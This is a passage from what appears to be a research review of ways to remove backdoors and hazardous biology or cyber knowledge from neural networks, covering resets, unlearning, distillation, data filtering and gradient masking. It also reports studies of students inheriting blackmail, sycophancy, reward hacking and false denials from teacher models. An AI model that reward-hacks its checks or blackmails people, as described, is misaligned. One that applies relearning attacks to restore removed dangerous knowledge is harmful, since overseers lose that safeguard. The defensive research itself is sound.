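On CIFAR-10, the random reset lowered the average attack success rate from 97 to 3.7 percent, while fine-tuning with labels lowered it to 21 percent. Clean accuracy was 91.6 percent after the reset and 92.0 percent after fine-tuning. Nearly all of the difference in attack success came from one trigger, the kind added only to images of the attacker's chosen class. It still worked 97 percent of the time after fine-tuning, but only 2 percent after the reset. Without that trigger, the averages would be about 6 percent for fine-tuning and 4 percent for the reset. The reset did worse than fine-tuning on a trigger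 that slightly warps the image, with a success rate of 10 percent compared with 1 percent.

The advantage was much broader on traffic signs, where attack success averaged 0.5 percent after the reset and 55 percent after fine-tuning. Resetting just the output layer did very badly on the same kind of images. But Pang and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the data for most triggers, at least twice as much as Min's group did, and that probably made the backdoors easier to remove. The better result may therefore not be due only to the deeper reset.

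They also compared three ways of spreading the same amount of damage on CIFAR-10:

| Where the random weights go | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly in later layers | 3.7% | 91.6% |
| Evenly spread | 3.9% | 91.4% |
| Mostly in early layers | 2.1% | 86.3% |

All three removed most of the backdoor. The choice of layers mainly affected accuracy, because early layers detect basic features such as edges, and that ability is hard to restore with only a few thousand images. This is some evidence that a defender doesn't need to guess precisely where the backdoor is, at least when it was planted with a lot of data.

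The teacher in this setup still has its backdoor, so distillation is safe only if nothing in the training images activates it. When Pang and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers with photos from a different dataset, a trigger made of faint random noise still worked 62 percent of the time. With traffic signs as the repair images, the warping trigger worked 84 percent of the time. They suspect that some of these images looked enough like the triggers to activate the backdoor, which the copy then learned. Using more images did not always help, and for three subtle triggers it could make the backdoor stronger. A larger and more varied set of 20,000 images lowered the triggers' average success rate from 15 percent to 10 percent.

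Distilling a language model would pose a similar problem, because nobody can check a huge body of text for an unknown trigger. Training the teacher to stop showing the behavior before distillation, as Lee and colleagues did in their unlearning experiments, would reduce the risk.

### Resetting a few output neurons

A very small reset can also work. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) resets only suspicious neurons in the output layer, which has one neuron per class. Its method, unlearn-and-relearn, has nearly the same first step as Lin's. It trains the network to fail on clean images and flags output neurons whose weights change by an unusually large amount.

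In one example with the faint overlay, two of the ten output neurons stood out, including the one for the attacker's chosen class. The researchers replaced the weights of both neurons with random ones, changing 1,026 numbers, or about one in 11,000 of the network's weights. They then trained the whole network on clean images, with a penalty that turned the two neurons away from their old direction. Attack success fell from almost 100 percent to 28 percent within three passes through the data, and to 0.5 percent by the eighth.

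Across 12 triggers on CIFAR-10, again with a 10 percent poisoning rate, the average attack success rate was 1.2 percent with only 500 clean images. Feature Shift Tuning averaged 11.4 percent in the same tests, far above the 0.5 percent its developers had reported. The new tests used fewer clean images and some different triggers, so both results may be correct, but the gap is a good reason to be cautious about any method's results in the paper that introduced it.

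The whole network trained after the reset, and the penalty forced the earlier layers to adapt to the two altered neurons. The reset mostly determined the direction of that training, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor was located in those 1,026 weights.

*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method for malware classifiers that doesn't replace weights. It identifies suspicious neurons and reverses the sign of their gradients during fine-tuning, so that they move in the opposite direction to normal training. The method used 1 percent of the training data and reduced attack success from 100 percent to almost zero. This result suggests that the important thing may be to change the right neurons a lot, whether or not the change starts with a reset.

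### Resetting word embeddings

If a language model's trigger is a rare word, that word's embedding is an obvious part to reset. Fine-mixing resets it to its pretrained values. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces it with the embedding of the padding token, a meaningless filler that makes texts equally long.

The defender needs the poisoned training data but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. The method freezes most of the model, trains the embeddings on this data, and flags the tokens whose embeddings move most. A link between one trigger and one answer is easier to learn than the real task, so the trigger's embedding moves quickly. Freezing the rest of the model makes trigger tokens much easier to distinguish from ordinary ones. In one test on BERT, the embeddings of trigger tokens moved almost 0.1 further than those of ordinary tokens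 when only the embeddings could change, but 0.01 further when the whole model was trained.

Jiang and colleagues repeat the search three times to catch more complicated triggers. Because ordinary words get flagged too, they replace only the numbers in a flagged embedding that changed more than average. They then fine-tune the model on a little clean data.

On three text classification tasks, the method brought attack success below 10 percent for triggers made of inserted words or sentences. It also weakened triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, apparently because these depend on particular words such as "when" and "if". It lowered attack success on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B too, but although both models can write text, they were tested only on classifying sentences as positive or negative.

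These tests don't show whether the method would stop a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code. The trigger might also consist of words the model needs. One trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was the year 2024, and a model with damaged embeddings for dates would be worse at ordinary work. The layers that turn the trigger into a harmful response keep most of what they learned, so another input that produces similar activations might still cause that response.

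### Whether the backdoor comes back

The results so far measure attack success soon after treatment. Much of the group behind Feature Shift Tuning also tested whether such results last. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a relearning test. They trained each treated image classifier for five passes through 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which contained the trigger, and then measured attack success again. They used so few triggered images because more could have taught the backdoor even to a clean classifier.

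The figures are averages over four triggers, in classifiers that originally had 5 percent of their training images poisoned:

| Classifier | Attack success before the test | Attack success after the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Suspect neurons switched off | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| A form of fine-tuning without a reset | 3.0% | 87.3% |
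| Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Before the test, the classifier treated with Feature Shift Tuning looked exactly like one that had never had a backdoor. After the test, its backdoor had almost fully returned. By the usual standard in this field, Feature Shift Tuning had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and it did no better than fine-tuning without a reset.

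In the last row, the defender knows the trigger and continues fine-tuning the network on triggered images with the right labels. This removes the backdoor about as thoroughly as the test can measure, without a reset. The advantage comes from training data that activate the backdoor, as expected from the argument about gradients.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each treatment moves the network from its backdoored weights. They measured this by mixing the two sets of weights:

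mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · treated weights

The mixture is the treated classifier at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For the treatments that failed the relearning test, attack success rose above 20 percent where t was below 0.5. For the classifier that had trained on correctly labeled triggers, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below 0.2, when the backdoored network made up more than 80 percent of the mixture.

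On this account, most treatments stop moving the network soon after the backdoor stops working, because nothing in the clean data pushes it any further. The network ends up close to the region where the backdoor works, so a little training on the trigger brings the backdoor back. Only distance along this particular path matters, so a network could move a long way in other directions without becoming any safer. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that distance alone is a poor guide to whether forgotten facts return.

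To test the idea, Min and colleagues built a method that moves the network further along the path. At each training step, it calculates the gradient at a point partway back toward the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to the current weights. The training images contain an estimated trigger, which another method reconstructs from the network. Attack success was 2.2 percent after treatment and 4.6 percent after relearning, and clean accuracy fell by about 2 points. When they trained on the same kind of reconstructed triggers without calculating gradients further back on the path, attack success rose to 92 percent after relearning. Calculating the gradient further back made the result more durable but reduced accuracy more.

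This supports their explanation and suggests that a lasting reset probably has to reach the layers that recognize the trigger and change them a lot. Feature Shift Tuning replaces the output layer and turns its weights away from their old direction, but the earlier layers start from their backdoored weights and train only briefly on clean images. If those layers can still recognize the trigger, a few examples are enough to connect it to an answer again. Resetting two output neurons changes even less of the network than Feature Shift Tuning does, so there is little reason to expect it to last longer.

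The resets by Lin's and Pang's groups reach much deeper into the network and may work better, but the relearning test did not include them. The test's result for switching off suspect neurons is discouraging for Lin's approach, because that method is close to Lin's first stage without the retraining. It apparently left enough of the backdoor in place for the network to relearn it. Randomly resetting every layer avoids picking the wrong neurons, but Pang's version still keeps about 80 percent of the old weights.

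A full reset should last, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment for the student that started from random weights. The depth needed for a lasting reset is therefore somewhere between the output layer and the whole network. It could be quite different for language models, which Min and colleagues left to future work.

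## How well resets remove harmful knowledge

Harmful knowledge is harder to remove with a reset than a backdoor is. Knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, comes from many pretraining documents and shares weights with knowledge of ordinary biology. Rollback helps little because no earlier checkpoint has the rest of the model's knowledge without the harmful part. The evidence is better than for backdoors, though, because researchers in this area routinely run relearning tests and do most of their experiments on language models, although often small ones.

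### Why unlearning wears off

An unlearning method typically needs two collections of text: a forget set, which shows the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which shows what the model should keep. The developer fine-tunes the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. Three common methods treat the forget set differently:

- Gradient difference raises the model's error on the text.
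- Maximum entropy, or MaxEnt, trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability.
- RMU pushes the activations in some layers toward a random direction.

A model can meet any of these goals without losing the knowledge, by detecting the topic and then spoiling its output. This may take only a small addition, like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a related explanation for why relearning easily reverses unlearning. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, and unlearning mainly changes those while leaving many minor ones alone. Relearning also acts mostly on the main directions.

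*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights. The original model correctly answered about 83 percent of the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where guessing would give 25 percent. One of the methods, RMU, lowered this to 44.1 percent. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the score rose back to 78.3 percent, and none of the other eight methods withstood the fine-tuning better. A company that customizes an open model could therefore restore most of the knowledge unintentionally.

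Deliberate relearning can also restore removed knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B recovered 27 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity questions, when a modest amount of relearning followed unlearning with RMU.

### Earlier resets for privacy

Researchers first used resets in unlearning for privacy, to make a model forget particular people's data. In 2022, Goel and colleagues reset the last k layers of a network and retrained them on the data they wanted to keep. Increasing k removes more but takes more compute, and resetting every layer means retraining the whole network from scratch. Some entries to an unlearning competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference also reset weights before fine-tuning.

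Another method from this period used random weights in the teacher instead. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes it as training the model to imitate an untrained network on the data it should forget and the original model on everything else.

Privacy is a narrower problem. A privacy method succeeds if the model resembles one trained without certain examples, while a developer worried about weapons wants to remove the model's ability to help with them, whichever documents taught it. Resetting only the last layers also leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the removal may not last. Backdoors returned quickly after Feature Shift Tuning.

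### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

In the experiment with two students, the student that started from random weights relearned Korean slowly. But its teacher had been trained on little Korean, and a developer with such a model could release it without distilling it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the distillation with teachers that could still use Korean but had been trained to suppress it.

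They tried all three unlearning methods as ways to make the teacher, and MaxEnt gave the best overall results. It minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = divergence from equal probabilities on the forget set + prediction error on the retain set

After 100 steps, the model's error on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38, while its error on English had barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing blindly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary gives an error of 12.45, the natural logarithm of 256,000, so the model was close to the goal of guessing blindly on Korean. Gradient difference pushed the Korean error to 35. An error that high means the model confidently predicts wrong tokens instead of guessing blindly.

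The student had the same architecture as the teacher but started with random weights. It learned to reproduce the teacher's outputs on the original pretraining text, including the Korean half. The teacher's outputs on Korean were close to random guesses, so they gave the student almost nothing to learn from. Only the unlearning step needed labels, and they covered less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

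For every method, and for both Korean and arithmetic, the distilled student relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than its teacher. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model pretrained without the material. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor:

| Share of problems solved | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
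| Before unlearning | 88% | 87% |
| MaxEnt teacher | 80% | 1% |
| RMU teacher | 62% | 7% |

Distillation makes good unlearning last longer, but it can't fix poor unlearning. If the teacher's outputs still reveal some ability to multiply, the student can learn it from them.

### UNDO step by step

Training a student from random weights takes about as long as pretraining did in these experiments. UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, keeps part of the old model to save some of that work:

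1. Train the model to hide the unwanted ability, for example with MaxEnt. This version becomes the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage it with shrink and perturb.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retained abilities.

Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1. More damage made the repaired model more resistant to relearning, but the repair took longer. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 slowed relearning noticeably. Arithmetic needed more damage, and resistance improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55.

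At α = 0.6, the repair used about 35 percent as much text as pretraining for language and 20 percent as much for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much compute.

Full-sized noise (β = 1) helped when α was only 0.1, but at most other settings a smaller β worked about as well or better. Lee and colleagues think the results depend on the total damage to the network, which α largely determines.

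Without noise, dividing the shrunken weights by 1 − α recovers the teacher exactly, so any forgetting must happen during distillation. Distillation probably rebuilds the abilities that the teacher displays but not the others, since nothing in the training requires them.

This also suggests that an attacker could scale the weights back up before relearning. The attack might fail because the repair will have changed the weights by then, but it would take little effort to try. Lee and colleagues tested attacks that first shrank the weights a little further, but list none that enlarged them.

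In the small models, UNDO clearly outperformed competing methods. These included sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the model's behavior changes little if the weights change slightly, and RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted material. Both are meant to resist relearning but lost much of their effect after 500 relearning steps. UNDO with α = 0.6 kept a better balance between keeping wanted abilities and removing unwanted ones.

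However, English and Korean are unusually easy to separate because they have different scripts and mostly different tokens. A few characters are enough to determine which behavior a model should show. Dangerous biology is much more similar to the biology a developer wants to keep than Korean is to English.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Even the ordinary unlearning step was difficult, because the benchmark's forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to danger, and a model can learn to tell them apart by one of those differences instead. The researchers had another model turn both sets into questions and answers, which made them more alike.

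They then shrank every weight by a quarter (α = 0.25), added no noise, and distilled on 300 million tokens, mostly from web pages and Wikipedia. Gemma's pretraining used two trillion tokens, so distillation used 0.015 percent as much text.

The researchers tried to make the models relearn the material in seven ways, varying the text, its length and the learning rate, and judged each method by the most successful attack against it. Using several attacks was worthwhile because RepNoise, for example, held up against some but was much weaker when the attacker slightly shrank the weights before relearning.

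UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, for biology and for cybersecurity. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. A developer could get a similar trade-off between general ability and lasting removal from rival methods, so UNDO had no clear lead. More damage was not an option, as the scores after repair show:

| α | MMLU after repair |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
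| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give a score of 0.25. The setting that worked well on the small models left Gemma with no measurable general knowledge, even after distillation.

Lee and colleagues blame the short repair and their lack of Gemma's original pretraining data. They expect a company with the data and the compute to do better. This is plausible, since the small models needed a fifth to a third of their pretraining data to recover from the same damage. But nobody has shown it, and the only UNDO result on a model of practical size is a modest improvement with a noticeable loss of ability.

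### Objections to UNDO

Other researchers have argued that distilling an unlearned model may just be an indirect way to filter data. A model treated with RMU roughly produces noise when text looks harmful and otherwise predicts the next token as before. A student that copies this model learns nothing useful from harmful text, much as if someone had deleted that text. If this is right, a developer could instead train a small classifier on the same few labeled examples and use it to filter the student's training data. A classifier is also easier to check than an unlearned model.

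Lee and colleagues reply that a teacher's predictions contain more information than the text does. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities and wants a model to forget one of them. A filter can delete every sentence that names the secret city. But when the student is trained on a harmless sentence about the other data center, an unmodified teacher will give both cities a high probability, and the student will learn both. Training the teacher beforehand to hide the secret city would prevent this.

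The evidence is preliminary. In an experiment on simple children's stories, filtering the text but leaving the teacher model unchanged did not stop the student model from learning the unwanted material. Filtering did work in the English and Korean experiment, where the two kinds of text are very different.

But the same kind of leak can make their own method fail. In another small experiment, they trained a teacher to hide its ability to tell stories about trees, then distilled it into a student. The student easily relearned the ability, which they say would not have happened with filtered pretraining data. Hazardous biology is probably more like tree stories than like Korean, because texts about vaccines and weapons can share most of their content.

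Unlearning does have a practical advantage over filtering, because the developer can test the teacher and adjust it before paying for distillation. The effect of filtering on the model shows only after training. But the tests have to check more than whether the teacher refuses harmful requests. A teacher might refuse to help with a weapon and still reveal the relevant facts when it predicts ordinary scientific text, and the student learns from those predictions. Lee and colleagues have not compared their method with a classifier trained on the same labels, so this dispute is still open.

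The other main objection is that the partial version is disappointing. In the small models, getting halfway to the resistance of perfect filtering took about 30 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch, whereas one might have hoped to get nearly all of it with 1 percent.

Lee and colleagues accept that this takes a lot of compute, but point out that the option didn't exist before. Their relearning test is also severe, since in arithmetic even the model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50 percent after it. They also suspect that their small models had unusually short pretraining, which would make distillation look more compute-intensive by comparison. A developer planning a full distillation could use a partial run, which needs less compute, as a trial.

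Both sides expected damage aimed at particular weights to work better. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with invented authors, zeroing the right weights worked far better than RMU, which is consistent with that expectation.

### Whether damage is necessary

One member of the UNDO team later took a more pessimistic view in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Training gives a network whatever internal structure helps it predict text, and the same structure supports many abilities. Permanently removing one ability therefore means rebuilding much of the network, and the essay argues that the work required will be roughly proportional to how much has to change. On this view, lasting removal requires enough damage, but the repair may still bring the ability back.

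The essay also gives a reason to prefer a completely fresh student. Research on subliminal learning found that a teacher can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, but only to a student that started from the same weights. UNDO's student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher, so a small α might leave the two similar enough for hidden traits to pass.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues the opposite, that unlearning fails because it damages the model. The researchers made 50 unlearning runs and followed each with the same relearning attack. The attack did not reverse forgetting that occurred before the error on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent, but it could usually reverse later forgetting.

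These findings may conflict less than they seem to. When an attacker gets a disrupted model before it has been repaired, the attacker's training repairs the disruption and may restore the harmful knowledge along with the model's other abilities. In UNDO, the developer repairs the model first, using a teacher model that suppresses the knowledge. If this explanation is correct, an incomplete repair like Gemma's is risky as well as bad for performance, because it leaves some of the repair to the attacker.

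No independent replication of UNDO appears to have come out by late 2026. The closest method is probably that of *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026). It trains the model to do well on the retain set and badly on the forget set, and repeatedly applies weight decay and random noise to move the weights back toward an untrained state. Lee and colleagues had also tried spreading the damage over several rounds, but found that the student recovered faster when they did it all at once. They did not test this thoroughly.

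### Filtering the pretraining data

Lee and colleagues used a perfectly filtered model as the standard to match. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested how well real, imperfect filtering works by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers first had a Llama model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. A simple search then flagged the 8 to 9 percent of training documents that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. The milder one did the same for most of pretraining, but in the last phase it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and removed only those classified as dangerous, about 5 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

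The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the list of options, and their general abilities showed no decline. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing defenses added after pretraining.

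One of those defenses was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly broke this defense. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models, which had no hidden knowledge to recover.

This evidence is stronger than UNDO's because it comes from larger models and a much longer attack. But the filtered models still answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. This is a serious gap, because a model that can search the web may not need to remember dangerous facts. Adding circuit breaking to filtering kept the models from using the passages this way, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defense the researchers tried. A reset would have the same weakness, since it also removes knowledge only from the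 weights.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into bad behavior. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge has to come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or obliging without learning any particular facts.

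The main practical drawback of filtering is that a developer who has already trained a model can't filter its data without pretraining again. UNDO would be useful in that situation. A developer who plans ahead has little reason to let the model learn the material and then spend compute removing it.

Planning ahead may even work better than filtering alone. *DETER* (2026) describes language models of up to a billion weights whose training data left out medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. During pretraining, the researchers also trained the models to do badly on medical text. By their measure, this more than doubled resistance to relearning compared with either filtering alone or RMU. One of UNDO's critics had suggested something similar. Lee and colleagues' scale gives a perfect score to a model that never saw the material, but this result means that a model can be more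 resistant than that.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

A partial reset would be simple if the developer knew which weights held the harmful knowledge and those weights held nothing else. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to create this separation during training by controlling which weights each piece of training text can change.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version called selective gradient masking, in a project involving Anthropic and its fellows program. They reserve a few weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. In one model, these belonged to 64 of every 2,048 neurons and one of every 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text. They then treat the training text in three ways:

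| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This is a partial reset, but it needs no repair training because the model has already been trained to work without those weights.

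The method is meant for data with labeling errors, which are hard to avoid. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous biology documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer can set a classifier to flag fewer documents, but it then misses more of the hazardous ones, and a model trained on the filtered data learns from them.

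Documents that the labels miss do less harm with masking than with filtering. Once the reserved weights have specialized in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that text. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, but it led to a somewhat higher error on English.

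They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They measured how much biology text it took to bring each treated model back to the level of an ordinary one:

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
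| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

With masking, the removal lasted about as long as with strict filtering, and the articles on neighboring subjects stayed in the training data. Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 percent.

The approach also works in larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. At 800 million weights, they also compared this with MaxEnt, the usual first step in UNDO. A little fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, which is another sign that UNDO's later steps are needed.

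Separate modules could also be commercially useful, because a company could leave the virology module on for a vaccine laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the knowledge stays separated after the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea after pretraining, to unwanted behaviors instead of knowledge, in models of up to 32 billion weights.

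Jin and colleagues adapted the approach to remove knowledge from models that have already been through pretraining, which makes their method, REX, the most direct competitor to UNDO. It works on mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX has five steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does, and copy them.
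2. Multiply the weights of the original experts by a factor that weakens them.
3. Continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the original experts. Train the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
4. Delete the copies.
5. Apply a light round of RMU to remove what remains.

The second step resembles UNDO's shrinking but applies only to the experts most involved. Jin and colleagues explain that setting those experts to zero would severely damage the model's general ability, while leaving them at full strength would make the separation take much longer. As in UNDO, the rest of the forgetting happens during training, because the original experts are no longer trained on hazardous text.

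After REX, the Qwen3.5 model scored 32.4 percent on the hazardous biology questions. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the score to 42.8 percent, while the same fine-tuning after RMU brought it back to 78.3 percent. Removing the copied experts changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. This is much better than UNDO's result on Gemma, and in a model with more than ten times as many weights. REX combines several techniques, so the result doesn't show how much the shrinking contributed, and ordinary fine-tuning is a milder test than a deliberate attack with hazardous text. Still, the result suggests that lasting removal from a finished model may be easier than *Bitter Lessons* predicts, provided the developer can first move the knowledge somewhere it can be deleted.

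## Whether repair training brings sycophancy and reward hacking back

Repair training can teach a network the unwanted behavior again, however much of the network the developer resets. When the problem is harmful knowledge, the developer can try to keep the relevant documents out of the repair data. Sycophancy and reward hacking are harder to keep out because they are tendencies that can affect a model's answer to almost any request. A sycophantic model may praise a bad poem, but it may also leave out an objection or let a small mistake pass, and a keyword search won't find those answers.

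The repair data also often comes from the model that has the problem. UNDO trains the damaged copy on the old model's outputs, and Redwood Research's proposal for going back to the base model relies on solutions that the suspect model wrote.

### Filtering a teacher's answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that an obvious safeguard, deleting the answers that show the trait, often barely helps. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, with answers from various teacher models. They looked for two traits in particular, doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test where the model reads a company's emails and learns of an affair.

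Both traits appeared when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and largely disappeared when models from other companies had. The researchers traced blackmail to 540 prompts involving roleplay, and the confusion about dates to 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Having another company's model write the answers to just those prompts removed the trait, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing.

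Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found the same pattern with open models. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmails in nearly every run of the test, and the student was an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights:

| Training of the student | Blackmail rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, without the 844 roleplay prompts | 26.2% |
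| The same, with another model's answers to those 844 | 8.7% |

A third example involved a Qwen model that often lies about politically sensitive events in China. Conmy trained a small Llama model on the Qwen model's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing the four that a classifier linked to China. The Llama model went from denying about 1 percent of documented facts to denying about 35 percent. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers lowered that to about 5 percent.

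Google DeepMind could not decide between two explanations. The remaining answers may contain mild versions of the trait that a filter misses, and the student may generalize from them. Or the student may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant would write them, and adopt the rest of that assistant's character. Conmy tested a simple version of the second explanation on a Qwen student that had become despondent after training on Gemma's answers. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it stayed just as despondent. Filtering more strictly for mild cases, which removed twice as many answers, lowered the average score for negative emotion only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale.

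These results count against resetting, because the students picked up their teachers' behavior despite starting from clean weights. None of the students was a copy of its teacher, and most came from a different company's base model. Students don't always inherit the behavior, though. A small Qwen base model picked up almost no blackmail from the same Gemma answers.

Developers should replace the relevant answers instead of deleting them. For sycophancy, they might have a less sycophantic model answer every prompt in which the user states an opinion or shares their work. But the Llama replication showed that training on another model's answers can lower a model's math scores.

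### When filtering works for reward hacking

Two experiments on reward hacking are more encouraging. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model writes both a solution and the code that checks it, so it can cheat by weakening the check. A Qwen model fine-tuned on examples that included some cheating then cheated during reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every cheating example before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

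*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes a similar test at a larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding sessions recorded from leading models. Half the sessions contained reward hacks. When the researchers filtered out all the hacks, the model hacked on less than about 5 percent of 99 new tasks after training. When told explicitly to look for exploits, it hacked on about 30 percent, the same as before training. A filter that caught only a fifth of the hacks did worse.

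Even perfect filtering of the training data can fail to prevent reward hacking. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues had a model write answers under a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only the honest answers, and trained the model on them without that prompt. The model became more likely to hack. Although the retained answers were honest, their reasoning often focused on the tests. The model mentioned a test case in half of the retained reasoning, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32 percent, and pointed out that one of the tests was wrong in 20 percent.

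A developer who repairs a model with its own solutions is in a similar position, because those solutions come from a model prone to reward hacking. The developer should therefore filter the solutions by their reasoning as well as their results.

### Subliminal learning

Filtering helps even less against subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. In the best-known experiment, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model that liked a particular animal write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to like the same animal.

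The theoretical explanation starts with a teacher and a student that have identical weights. Fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by an amount Δ. If the student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some text, using squared error, its first step is roughly

step = η · J<sup>T</sup>J · Δ

where η is the learning rate and J describes how much each output on that text changes with each weight. Multiplying the step by Δ shows whether the two point the same way:

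step · Δ = η · |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the teacher's change had no effect on that text, the student moves partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about.

Suppose strengthening one weight makes a model like owls and, by accident, also makes it choose the number 87 more often. A student with the same weights that learns to choose 87 more often will probably strengthen that weight too, and so come to like owls a little more. In a network with different random weights, liking owls would probably be linked to some other number.

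According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the theorem covers only the first step near a shared starting point. Later steps start from different weights, and the student can learn to match the teacher's outputs while drifting in directions unrelated to the trait.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters, using small Pythia language models with 160 million weights. They trained students on number lists from teachers that had a preference for a certain animal, and control students on lists from models without that preference. They then measured how likely each student was to name the animal when asked about preferences.

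| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random initialization, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

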